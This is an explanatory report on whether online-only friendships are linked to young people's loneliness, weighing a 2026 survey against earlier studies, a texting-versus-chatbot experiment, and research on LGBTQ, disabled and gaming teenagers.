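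In-person friends could also create a link between online friendship quality and loneliness. In *Where Teens Find Belonging*, Chidekel, Ho and colleagues (2025) found that American teenagers with the strongest offline support also reported the strongest sense of belonging online. If the same is true of online-only friendships, people with closer online-only friends will tend to have better in-person friends too, and should be less lonely for that reason alone.

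For example, suppose 55% of those with a high-quality online-only friendship also have a high-quality in-person one, compared with 30% of those with a low-quality online-only friendship. Suppose also that 18% of people with a high-quality in-person friendship are lonely, compared with 30% of everyone else, regardless of the quality of their online-only friendship. The loneliness rates in the two online-only groups would then be about 23% and 26%. In this example the three-point gap comes entirely from in-person friendships, and the weak link reported could too. To find out, the analysts could compare people whose in-person friendships are equally good but whose online-only friendships differ in quality.

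However, the 2025 finding may not apply to online-only friendships, because belonging online includes feeling at home in a group chat with school friends. Chidekel and colleagues found that teenagers felt the strongest sense of belonging on messaging apps and social media.

The survey's questions may also work less well for online-only friendships. Being there for an in-person friend might mean turning up at their door, while being there for an online-only friend might mean answering a message late at night. The researchers' warning about differing expectations was about AI companionship, but expectations could also differ between online-only and in-person friends.

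If so, the 41% and 26% are not fully comparable, and the questions may also be worse at separating close online friendships from distant ones. Suppose 20% of people with a truly close online-only friend are lonely, against 30% of those with a distant one. If the two groups are the same size and the rating puts one in five people from each in the wrong category, the measured rates become 22% and 28%, and the difference shrinks from ten points to six.

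With several questions about each friendship, the researchers could check whether the answers agree with each other as well for online-only friends as for in-person ones. If they agree much less, the rating is probably less reliable for online-only friendships. This check can't show whether respondents understood closeness in the same way.

Online-only friends might also meet needs other than company. They may share a rare interest, give advice, or understand something that people nearby do not. McClain's finding that LGBTQ adults are especially likely to make friends online is consistent with this, although it doesn't show what those adults get from the friendships. A friend who lives far away may be good at all of this without being someone to spend time with in person.

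A weakness of this explanation is that the survey measured how supportive and close friendships were, and both might be expected to reduce loneliness. For the explanation to hold, meeting the other needs would have to matter enough for people to value the friendship, without making them feel much less alone.

The survey data can test the idea only indirectly. Analysts could compare equally lonely people to see whether those with better online-only friendships have fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. They would need different survey questions to learn what young people turn to each friend for.

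Finally, lonely young people may put more effort into their online-only friendships and so become closer to those friends. The high-quality group would then have started out lonelier. If a close friend made them less lonely, they might end up about as lonely as people with more distant online friends, and the benefit wouldn't appear in the survey. Each respondent answered only once, so the data can't show whether this happened.

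### Not worthless, and not an "effect"

A result like this doesn't show whether online-only friendships help people, harm them or have no effect. The comparison across quality levels would show no difference if low-, medium- and high-quality friendships all helped, or all harmed, people by a similar amount.

Research on digital connection more generally shows a similar pattern. The White Hatter's *Digitally Connected but Lonely?* (2026) discusses a report by the Child Mind Institute, an American children's mental health charity, in which 72% of teenagers said that doing things together online helped them feel connected. Yet lonely teenagers reported nearly the same level of digital connection as their less lonely peers. Digital connection can therefore help most teenagers feel connected without explaining why some are lonelier than others. The report covers all kinds of digital connection,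 so it is only a parallel to the result for online-only friends.

Gault writes that online friendships "have the same effect on loneliness" however highly young people rate them. "Effect" implies that the friendships change how lonely people are, but the survey shows only an association. "Same" is too strong, because the researchers ruled out only a comparable difference. "Online friendships" could also include mixed friendships, which the researchers' sentence doesn't cover. A more accurate version would be: "Among young people with an online-only friend, those who rated the friendship more highly were not much less lonely, if at all."

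## Do online-only friendships cause loneliness, or do lonely people seek them?

The 2026 survey can't settle this, because each young person answered only once. Experiments and studies that follow people over time give some reason to doubt that online-only friendships make most young people lonelier. However, much of that research concerns messaging or social media in general, so it is only indirect evidence about online-only friendships.

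It is uncertain whether young people with online-only friends are lonelier, because the closest finding is about frequent online contact with strangers or online-only friends, rather than simply having an online-only friend. If they are lonelier, there are three main explanations.

### Three explanations

An online-only friendship could take time from in-person ones, an effect researchers call displacement. A teenager who spends every evening in a game with a distant friend may stop going out with friends from school. If displacement causes loneliness, time with in-person friends should fall after the online friendship begins, and loneliness should rise after that. Someone who already rarely saw anyone in person would have little in-person time to lose.

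Loneliness may also come first and lead people to look for friends online. For example, a 16-year-old who moves to a new town might miss their old friends and join a group chat to find company.

Or something else could cause both the loneliness and the online-only friendships. A tense home life, for example, may leave a teenager unhappy and unable to invite anyone over, and may also lead them to turn to online friends. In that case, starting or ending an online-only friendship would make no difference to their loneliness as long as things at home stayed the same.

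| Explanation | What happens first | Effect of giving randomly chosen people an online-only friend | Loneliness gap among people with similar home lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friendship takes time from in-person friends | The online-only friendship begins | More loneliness | Remains |
| Lonely people look for friends online | Loneliness rises | No increase in loneliness, and perhaps a decrease | Remains |
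| Home life leads to both | Home life gets worse | No change | Disappears |

### Why a single survey can't choose between them

Suppose a survey of 1,000 young people finds that 400 have an online-only friend and 600 don't. In the first group 30% are lonely, compared with 20% in the second. Each explanation could produce exactly these invented figures:

- **Displacement:** A year earlier, 20% of both groups were lonely. The 400 then made online-only friends and saw less of their other friends, which made another 40 of them lonely.
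- **Lonely people seeking friends:** 240 of the 1,000 were already lonely. Half of the lonely people made an online-only friend, compared with 37% of the others, and nobody's loneliness changed.
- **Home life:** 200 of the 1,000 have a difficult home life. Of these, 60% are lonely and two-thirds have an online-only friend. Among the other 800, 15% are lonely and one-third have an online-only friend. Within each type of home, people with and without an online-only friend are equally lonely.

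If the online-only friendships had never begun, 40 fewer people would be lonely in the first case, but the number would not change in the other two.

A survey that asks about home life can test the third explanation. If that explanation were right, the gap would disappear when analysts compared people from similar homes. A remaining gap wouldn't show whether the friendship or the loneliness came first, and it could also come from another shared cause that the survey didn't measure, such as shyness.

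Asking people when they made the friend and how lonely they felt beforehand would help a little. But the answers would depend on memory, and someone who is lonely now may remember the past as lonelier than it was.

Online-only friendships could reduce loneliness even if the people who have them are still lonelier than average. Suppose 140 of the 400 were lonely before they made an online-only friend, and the friendship ended the loneliness of 20. At the time of the survey, 120 would still be lonely, or 30%, compared with 20% in the other group. A reader might wrongly conclude from those percentages that online-only friends make people lonely.

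### Home life

Young people with the best home circumstances rate their lives 3.4 points higher than those with the worst, which suggests that things outside friendship matter a great deal.

The financial measure covered whether young people felt their household had enough to live on, not just its income. The safety comparison was between young people who always felt safe at home and those who never did. A good relationship with a caregiver involved support, trust and closeness.

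The researchers adjusted for digital habits, so the 3.4-point difference doesn't simply reflect more time online among young people with difficult home lives. But the figure applies only to people who differ on all three measures at once, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. Improving a family's finances, for example, wouldn't necessarily raise a young person's rating by a third of that amount.

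Home life can explain a link between online-only friends and wellbeing only if it also affects who has online-only friends. News accounts of the survey don't report whether it does, and the effect could go either way. A teenager who feels unsafe at home might stay in their bedroom and talk to people online, or might stay out with local friends for as long as possible.

As with family finances and loneliness, even a strong factor creates only a small gap between young people with and without an online-only friend unless their home lives are very different. Suppose 10% of those with an online-only friend have the worst combination of finances, safety and caregiver relationship, compared with 5% of those without one, and everyone else has the best combination. The groups' average life evaluations would differ by only 0.17 points (3.4 × 0.05). For a half-point gap, the shares would have to differ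 by about 15 percentage points.

Most people fall between the two extremes, so a real calculation would be more complicated. It would also need a separate figure for loneliness, since the 3.4 points refer to life evaluation. Young people without a trusted adult outside the family more often have no close friends, which also suggests that relationships with adults and with friends are connected.

As with the friendship ratings, low mood could make this gap larger than the true effect of home life. Feeling unsafe at home is a serious problem whatever its effect on these ratings.

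### Digital attachment and short videos

Digital attachment is the survey's measure of device use and dependence. Pronounced loneliness was about twice as common among young people with very high digital attachment as among those with low attachment. In the very high group, 51% had symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression, compared with 23% of the low group.

These gaps are large, but they compare only people at the two ends of the scale. The measure also mixes behavior with feelings. Feeling lost without a phone may itself be a sign of anxiety, and an anxious person may use a phone in bed because they can't sleep. Some of the link with anxiety could therefore come from the measure's design.

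High attachment also doesn't imply that someone has online-only friends. A teenager could spend half the night messaging classmates, or watching videos without talking to anyone. If online-only friendships keep young people up at night, the lost sleep could make them lonelier even if they spend just as much time with in-person friends.

Watching short videos, which 72% of young people did often or very often, was the only online activity in the survey linked to lower life evaluations after the researchers allowed for other factors. Long videos showed no similar link. An hour of long videos leaves just as little time for friends as an hour of short ones, so lost time alone probably doesn't explain the result.

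Actively communicating with others online had no noticeable link with life evaluation either, according to Век's article on family and the digital environment. This finding is more relevant to online-only friendships than the video results are. If talking to people online did serious harm by displacing better company, those who did it most should rate their lives lower. But the category includes talking to school friends, and a benefit from that could hide some harm from talking to strangers.

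The short-video result may not show that the videos cause harm. Many young people scroll when they feel lonely, so unhappiness could lead to more scrolling as well as result from it.

### The older debate about online communication

Researchers have disagreed about displacement since the early years of home internet access, and asked similar questions about television before that. In *Internet Paradox*, an influential early study published in 1998, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 American households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more tended to talk less with their families, have fewer social contacts over time, and become lonelier and more depressed.

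The study had no comparison group of households without the internet. It also took place when few people were online, so a new user would often have found none of their existing friends there. Online contact was much more likely to be with strangers than it is for a teenager today.

The opposing view, the stimulation hypothesis, is that online communication brings existing friends closer and leads them to spend more time together. Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter tested it against displacement in a 2007 paper, *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, using a survey of 1,210 Dutch young people aged 10 to 17. Those who used instant messaging more, mostly to talk to friends they already had, spent more time with those friends and had better friendships, both of which were linked to higher wellbeing. Use of public chat rooms, where young people more often talked to strangers, showed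 no such link.

The Dutch survey also questioned people only once, so, like the 2026 survey, it can't establish cause. Its contrast between messaging and chat rooms is still relevant, because the stimulation hypothesis is mainly about in-person and mixed friendships. It holds that messages lead to more time with friends or keep an existing friendship going. Two people who never meet can still grow closer by messaging, but they don't gain time together in person.

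A second debate is about who benefits. In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, published in 2002, Kraut and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The "rich get richer" hypothesis is that sociable people with plenty of support gain most from the internet because they use it to add to what they already have. The social compensation hypothesis is that people who lack company gain most because they can find it online. The second hypothesis drew on 1998 work by Katelyn McKenna and John Bargh about people who found online groups for identities they hid elsewhere.

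When Kraut and colleagues followed up with 208 of the original participants, the harmful associations had largely faded. In a new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or television, internet use was generally associated with better outcomes. Consistent with the "rich get richer" hypothesis, the benefits were greater for extraverts and people with more social support, while those with less support tended to do worse.

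If sociable young people made most of the online-only friends, respondents to the 2026 survey with such friends would probably be less lonely than others, but if lonely young people made most of them, those respondents would probably be lonelier, at least at first. The finding about frequent contact with strangers or online-only friends fits the second pattern better, but the link that Chidekel and colleagues found between offline support and belonging online fits the first.

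Both results can be right, because people can feel they belong online without having online-only friends. Lonely people could also seek online friends more often than others do without benefiting more from them. The social compensation hypothesis is that they do benefit more, so evidence that they look for company online is not enough to confirm it.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers can find out whether loneliness or online-only friendship comes first by surveying the same people repeatedly. Suppose they start with 1,000 young people who have no online-only friends, 200 of whom are lonely. If 30% of the lonely people and 15% of the others make an online-only friend within six months, that would suggest lonely people seek such friends. If both groups make these friends at the same rate, but the people who make them become lonelier than the people who don't, it would be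 more likely that online-only friendships cause loneliness by displacing in-person contact.

Such a study can also compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. This removes the influence of traits that stay the same between surveys, such as shyness. Changes in a person's life can still affect the results. For example, if a teenager changes schools between two surveys, the move could cause both the loneliness and the new online friendship.

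Valkenburg and Peter used this approach in a 2009 study of instant messaging, which surveyed 812 Dutch adolescents twice, six months apart. Those who used messaging more at the first survey had better friendships at the second, apparently because they shared more personal matters online. This is better evidence for stimulation than the 2007 survey, but it too concerns existing friends.

*Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, a much larger study published in 2019 by Amy Orben, Tobias Dienlin and Andrew Przybylski, used yearly data on 12,672 British young people aged 10 to 15. It found that the links between a person's social media use and life satisfaction over time were small at best and ran in both directions. This makes it less likely that time on social media does large, general harm. But the study measured neither loneliness nor online-only friendships, and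 yearly surveys could miss effects that last only a few weeks.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a 2026 study that applied the method to chatbots. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year about chatbot use and loneliness. A study of online-only friends could use the same design, with more frequent surveys around times when friendships often change, such as starting university.

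Answering this question requires studies that separate young people's online-only friendships from offline ones and from those that are both. Very few studies have done this, according to an article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

The 2026 sample would be large enough for a useful follow-up. About 10,000 respondents have no online-only friend. If 10% of them made one within a year, researchers could compare those 1,000 or so people with the 9,000 who still had none. With random sampling, the margin of error for the difference in loneliness would be about three percentage points. If half the respondents dropped out, the margin would still be only about four points. However, the results could mislead if lonely people were more likely to drop out.

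### An experiment with strangers

Experiments can separate the effects of contact from the loneliness people already had. When researchers decide at random who talks to whom, lonely people and people with difficult home lives are about equally likely to end up in each group, so differences that appear afterward are probably due to the contact.

A team at the University of British Columbia did this with 296 first-semester students. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the team assigned each student one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with "Sam", an AI chatbot the team had designed to act like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal. All three activities took place on Discord, a chat app.

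The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out, before the study and on day 15. Only those who had texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Antipov reports a fall of about 2% for the chatbot group, and UBC reports that the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

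The 9% is a fall in the loneliness score, not the share of students who stopped being lonely. If the students had answered the full 20-question UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, and started with an average score of 45 (an invented figure), a 9% fall would bring the average to about 41, and a 2% fall to about 44. The 9% fall is a modest improvement, but respectable for two weeks of texting a stranger.

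*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports that the team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward. But each group had only about 100 students, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the chatbot.

The chatbot did improve students' moods compared with journaling, and its messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. But students were more likely to show care in return when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that supporting someone else helps people feel that they matter. If that is right, online-only friends have an advantage over AI companions, since people can support a friend they have never met. The experiment didn't test Li's explanation separately, so it remains a plausible guess.

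An assigned texting partner is somewhat like an online-only friend, because the two communicated by text and started as strangers, as many online-only friends do. The students who texted each other were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended, so some pairs may have been becoming friends.

There are several important differences, though:

- The partners had just started university and had an obvious experience in common. They could probably also have met on campus, unlike friends in different countries.
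- The researchers chose the partners and gave both of them a reason to reply every day. A stranger in a game may be rude or disappear after a week.
- A daily exchange of texts can take a few minutes. An online-only friendship can take several evenings a week for years, so it has much more potential to displace time with friends in person.
- University students have many chances to meet people. The effect might be larger for a 15-year-old with no in-person friend, or smaller for someone who already has close friends at school.

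The experiment is therefore good evidence that a little regular online contact with a stranger can reduce loneliness, at least for new students. This makes it less likely that such contact is itself harmful, and so more likely that the higher loneliness in the 2026 survey has other causes. But the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of online friendships that take up most of someone's free time.

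Testing displacement requires an experiment that frees up time. The ChatGPT study by Zhao, Kraut and colleagues did this by having some participants give up AI assistants for two weeks. Some participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. At the end of the break, those who gave up AI were less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after they started using it again, the difference was 0.16. The later estimate is too imprecise to show that the benefit had grown, but it suggests that the benefit lasted.

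The same method would be harder to apply to online-only friends. Asking people to stop talking to a friend for two weeks would free up time but also take away the friend, and a rise in loneliness could hide a benefit from the extra time. Researchers could instead ask a randomly chosen group to limit online contact to a few hours a week, which would keep the friendship going, and then check whether people used the extra time to see friends in person.

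## Do other surveys agree, and whom do online friends help?

Other surveys also show that online-only friendships are common and that contact with people known offline is more clearly linked to wellbeing. But the two most similar surveys, a 2025 survey of American teenagers and an international survey of 15-year-olds, don't report whether teenagers with an online-only friend are lonelier than those without one. The evidence that these friendships help particular groups, such as LGBTQ or disabled teenagers, comes mostly from small studies and from what young people say about their friends.

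### Friends American teenagers have never met

In an earlier Digital Wellness Lab survey, Chidekel and colleagues asked 1,598 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 about online-only friends. They ran the survey on an online research platform between 16 July and 8 August 2025. Half said they had close friends they knew from online spaces and had never met in person. Boys were more likely than girls to say so (57% against 43%).

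The 50% is well above the 2026 median of 37%, but the two figures don't conflict, since the United States could be one of the countries above the median.

The difference in age probably explains only part of the gap. About 39% of the 2025 sample were 13 or 14, too young for the 2026 survey. If 37% of the 15- to 17-year-olds had an online-only friend, about 71% of the 13- and 14-year-olds would have to have one for the total to reach 50%.

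The 2025 questionnaire included a standard three-question loneliness scale, so the lab could compare teenagers who had an online-only friend with those who didn't. With about 800 teenagers in each group, it could detect a gap of around four or five percentage points. The published report doesn't include this comparison, but it does say that girls were slightly lonelier than boys, although boys were more likely to have an online-only friend. This is only weak evidence against the idea that these friendships make teenagers much lonelier, because boys and girls differ in many other ways.

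In the same survey, 71% of the teenagers said they had developed meaningful friendships online, and 67% said their online friends were as important to them as the friends they knew in person. Around two-thirds had online friends who cared about their feelings, gave good advice or helped with practical problems.

These answers can also cover friends the teenagers met online and now see in person, because the questionnaire by Chidekel and colleagues introduces the items as being about friendships with people they met online. Another summary by the Digital Wellness Lab applies the 67% only to teenagers with online-only friends. If the figure covers the whole sample, as the report's wording suggests, at least 17 of every 67 who agreed had no close online-only friend.

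Some of those 17 were probably thinking of friends they had since met in person. Among teenagers who use social media, 35% said they frequently meet up with someone they first met there. Others of the 17 may have had no online friends, since the items offered two levels of agreement and two of disagreement, but no "not applicable" option.

The 67% does not necessarily contradict the 2026 ratings, in which young people were less likely to rate an online-only friendship highly than an in-person one. Someone can call one friendship "just as important" as another when both are rather distant.

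### Offline support and belonging online

Young people with strong offline support from friends or at school also tend to feel a strong sense of belonging online, but the survey did not find this link for support from family. The lab's summary of the survey by Chidekel and colleagues presents the link as general.

The researchers split the teenagers into a bottom quarter, a middle half and a top quarter on each kind of offline support. They compared how much belonging each group felt on five types of platform: messaging apps, social media, video games, forums and video-sharing sites. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

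| Offline measure | Bottom quarter | Middle half | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with friends | 2.69–3.38 | 3.70–3.96 | 3.65–4.12 |
| Belonging at school | 3.15–3.59 | 3.51–3.85 | 3.88–4.16 |
| Family support | 3.12–3.53 | 3.83–4.02 | 3.33–3.91 |
| General sense of belonging | 3.24–3.62 | 3.74–3.96 | 3.40–3.94 |

Teenagers in the middle half for family support and general belonging felt the most belonging online. Chidekel and colleagues suggest that teenagers with the most support have less need to look for belonging online, while those with the least want it but lack the friends and social footing that would help them find it.

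The way people answer questionnaires may also have shaped these results. In the survey, 72% of teenagers agreed that they have "a place at the table with others" and 56% agreed that they feel like an outsider, so at least 28% must have agreed with both. Some of them may feel both, but others probably tend to agree with whatever they read.

The questions about friends, school and online belonging are all worded positively, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on all three, which would create a correlation between them. The same people would score near the middle on the general belonging scale, because it mixes positive and negative statements. This tendency would produce the pattern in the table for three of the four measures, but it wouldn't explain the family result, because the family questions are all worded positively too.

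The bottom quarter felt the least belonging online, or tied for the least, on every measure and every type of platform. Chidekel and colleagues conclude that this counts against the social compensation hypothesis.

Their own figures on contact complicate that conclusion. On all five types of platform, the quarter of teenagers with the lowest general belonging talked to online friends more often than the quarter with the highest. Their average frequency scores ranged from 2.64 to 2.97 out of 5, compared with 2.19 to 2.63 for the top quarter. The middle half again had the highest scores, at 3.11 to 3.41. So teenagers who feel they don't belong may well turn to online friends more than those who feel they belong most, without finding as much belonging there. When the researchers grouped teenagers by belonging at school instead, those with the least belonging had the least contact with online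 friends.

The contact result resembles the 2026 finding that loneliness is more common among young people who often communicate with strangers or online-only friends. In the 2025 survey, over a third of the American teenagers often interacted with online friends, and over a third often interacted with strangers. If the 2026 respondents were similar, strangers were a large part of the combined category and could matter a lot to that finding.

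### Kinds of internet use

The World Happiness Report has far more data, but on a broader question. One of its chapters, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), analyzes answers from about 264,000 students aged 15 in 47 countries. The answers come from the 2022 round of PISA, an international programme that tests school students and asks about their lives. Students reported how many hours they spent on seven online activities on a typical weekday and how satisfied they were with life.

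Life satisfaction was higher among students who spent more of their time on communication, news, learning and creating content, and lower among those who spent more on social media, gaming and browsing for fun. For social media, gaming and browsing, average satisfaction peaked at less than an hour a day and then fell, especially for girls. For the other activities, it peaked at one to three hours, then fell for girls and stayed almost flat for boys.

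Hours on social media were weakly correlated with life satisfaction, at −0.08 among girls and −0.02 among boys. Those hours accounted for less than 1% of the variation in girls' life satisfaction, while a sense of belonging at school accounted for about 11% (a correlation of 0.34). Helliwell and colleagues make no causal claims.

The communication and gaming results don't show whether online-only friends are good or bad for students, because the categories describe what students do, not whom they do it with. A 15-year-old who talks over a headset while playing a game with a friend in another country is both gaming and communicating. Students often counted the same hour under several activities, and their answers added up to more than three times the total leisure and learning time they reported elsewhere in the survey.

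Most online communication is probably with classmates and family, so the overall result could hide a different one for online-only friends. Suppose 80% of the students who communicate online a lot talk mainly to people they know offline and rate their lives 0.3 points above average, while the other 20% talk mainly to online-only friends and rate theirs 0.3 points below. The group would still be 0.18 points above average.

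The chapter's evidence from Latin America has the same limitation. In a 2021 Mexican survey of people aged 15 and over, more frequent use of WhatsApp and Facebook was associated with higher life satisfaction, while use of X, Instagram and TikTok was generally associated with worse mood and more mental health problems. Helliwell and colleagues attribute this to the difference between platforms built for social connection and those built around content chosen by an algorithm. But people mostly use WhatsApp with contacts whose phone numbers they already have, so the result may reflect in-person and mixed friendships more than friendships between people who have never met.

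The countries don't match well either. The United States, Canada and Australia were all in the 2026 survey, but none has life satisfaction data in PISA 2022.

### Young people with fewer potential friends nearby

Online-only friends may matter most to young people who struggle to find friends locally. The evidence is best for LGBTQ people. McClain reports that in a Pew survey in May and June 2026, 45% of LGBTQ adults in the United States said they first met at least one of their friends online, compared with 22% of other adults.

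Part of that gap is due to age. LGBTQ adults are younger on average, and 43% of all adults under 30 have a friend they met online, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. If half of LGBTQ adults were under 30, 30% were 30 to 49, 15% were 50 to 64 and 5% were older (an invented mix), age alone would put their figure at about 33% and explain about half of the gap. Many of these friendships are no longer online-only, and the survey doesn't show whether they make anyone less lonely.

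*Out Online* (2013), a report by the education charity GLSEN and its research partners, used a large American survey from 2010 and 2011. It reported that 50% of LGBT teenagers had at least one close online friend, compared with 19% of other teenagers. Michele Ybarra, Kimberly Mitchell and colleagues (2015) analyzed answers from 5,542 participants aged 13 to 18 and found that LGBT teenagers were more likely than others to rate their online friends as better than their in-person friends at giving emotional support.

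Ybarra and colleagues also found that teenagers with good in-person support were less likely to be bullied, both online and offline, but those with good online support were not. This may be because a friend at the same school can sit with someone at lunch or step in when trouble starts, while a distant friend can only listen afterward. The study found more emotional support from online friends but didn't establish whether those friends reduced loneliness.

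In a small trial by Miriam Stewart and colleagues (2011), 22 Canadian adolescents with cerebral palsy or spina bifida met online every week for six months, in groups led by five mentors with the same conditions. Participants said they had more contact with other teenagers and felt less lonely. The trial had no comparison group, so some of them might have felt better anyway. Organized meetings with a mentor are also easier to keep going than a friendship that two teenagers maintain by themselves.

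Research on rural teenagers is more often about internet access than friendship. Keith Hampton and Inyoung Shin surveyed 3,258 students in rural Michigan and found that poor internet access and strict parental limits on media were linked to lower self-esteem than heavy media use was. Being unable to reach school friends in the evenings could explain the lower self-esteem as well as having no online-only friends could.

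Devoted gamers report many online friendships. Helena Cole and Mark Griffiths (2007) surveyed 912 players of large online role-playing games from 45 countries. About three-quarters had made good friends in the game, and around two-fifths would discuss sensitive matters with those friends that they wouldn't discuss with offline friends. The players volunteered, so people who loved the social side of the games were probably overrepresented. The survey is good evidence that close friendships form in games, but it doesn't show how lonely the players would have been without those friends.

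The Digital Wellness Lab already has some of the data needed to compare these groups. Its 2025 questionnaire covered sexual identity and diagnoses including autism, chronic illness and physical disability. Of the teenagers surveyed, 164 identified as transgender. Chidekel and colleagues write that an analysis covering all gender and sexual identities is underway.

### The case for online-only friendships

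People who value these friendships argue that a friend is someone who knows you, cares what happens to you and can be relied on, and that none of this requires meeting in person. Chidekel and colleagues similarly write that supporting healthy online relationships means treating them as real and meaningful.

The internet also gives people a much wider choice of friends. Suppose one teenager in 200 has a particular passion, illness or identity. In a school of 400, that teenager would find only one other student who shares it, and that student might be four years older or unpleasant. The teenager could find thousands of others online.

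Some people also find it easier to let others get to know them when they can't be seen. Mats Steen, a Norwegian man with a muscle-wasting disease, spent much of his time playing World of Warcraft, and his parents believed he had few friends. After he died in 2014, aged 25, his father posted the news on his blog. Players in several countries who had regarded him as a close friend sent messages, and some travelled to the funeral. The documentary *The Remarkable Life of Ibelin* (2024) tells his story.

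Defenders of online-only friendship would add that comparing it with in-person friendship is often unfair, because the realistic alternative for someone like Steen was no friend at all. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) quotes the 2026 report's conclusion that no form of connection is "inherently better or worse", and that the quality of relationships and their social context matter greatly.

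This case relies mainly on what people say about their friends. Their answers are strong evidence that they value these friends but weaker evidence about loneliness, since people can treasure a friend and still be lonely. The best experimental support is the study in which new university students became less lonely after texting each other.

### The case for concern

The main safety worry is that a young person can't easily tell who an online-only friend is. Unlike with a friend from school, they may not know the friend's family, reputation or other acquaintances. Parents and teachers are also less likely to notice when such a friendship goes wrong.

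Janis Wolak, David Finkelhor and Kimberly Mitchell (2004) studied 129 American sex crimes against minors in which the offender had met the victim online. Most offenders did not hide that they were adults, and in half the cases the victim was described as feeling in love with or close to the offender. Warnings about strangers in disguise would not have applied to many of these cases, because the victims thought of the adult as a friend or partner.

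The young people most likely to form close online relationships may be those most at risk. The same three researchers (2003) analyzed a national telephone survey of 1,501 internet users aged 10 to 17, of whom 210 had a close relationship with someone they had met online. These relationships were more common among girls who had a lot of conflict with their parents, boys who communicated little with theirs, and highly troubled teenagers of either sex. Lonely teenagers may also find it harder to end a bad friendship because they badly want a friend.

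The crime study shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is. It started from cases known to the police, so it left out online friendships that did no harm and the many crimes of this kind that police never learn about. Both studies date from the era of open chat rooms. Games and social media have since made it normal for teenagers to talk to people they haven't met, so those who do may be a less troubled group today.

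The other concern is that online friends, even harmless ones, may take time away from friends seen in person. Another chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) provides some indirect support for this. Internet use had a more negative link with wellbeing among people who described themselves as highly socially active, as one would expect if it replaced time with friends. But the chapter measured internet use of every kind, not just time spent with online-only friends.
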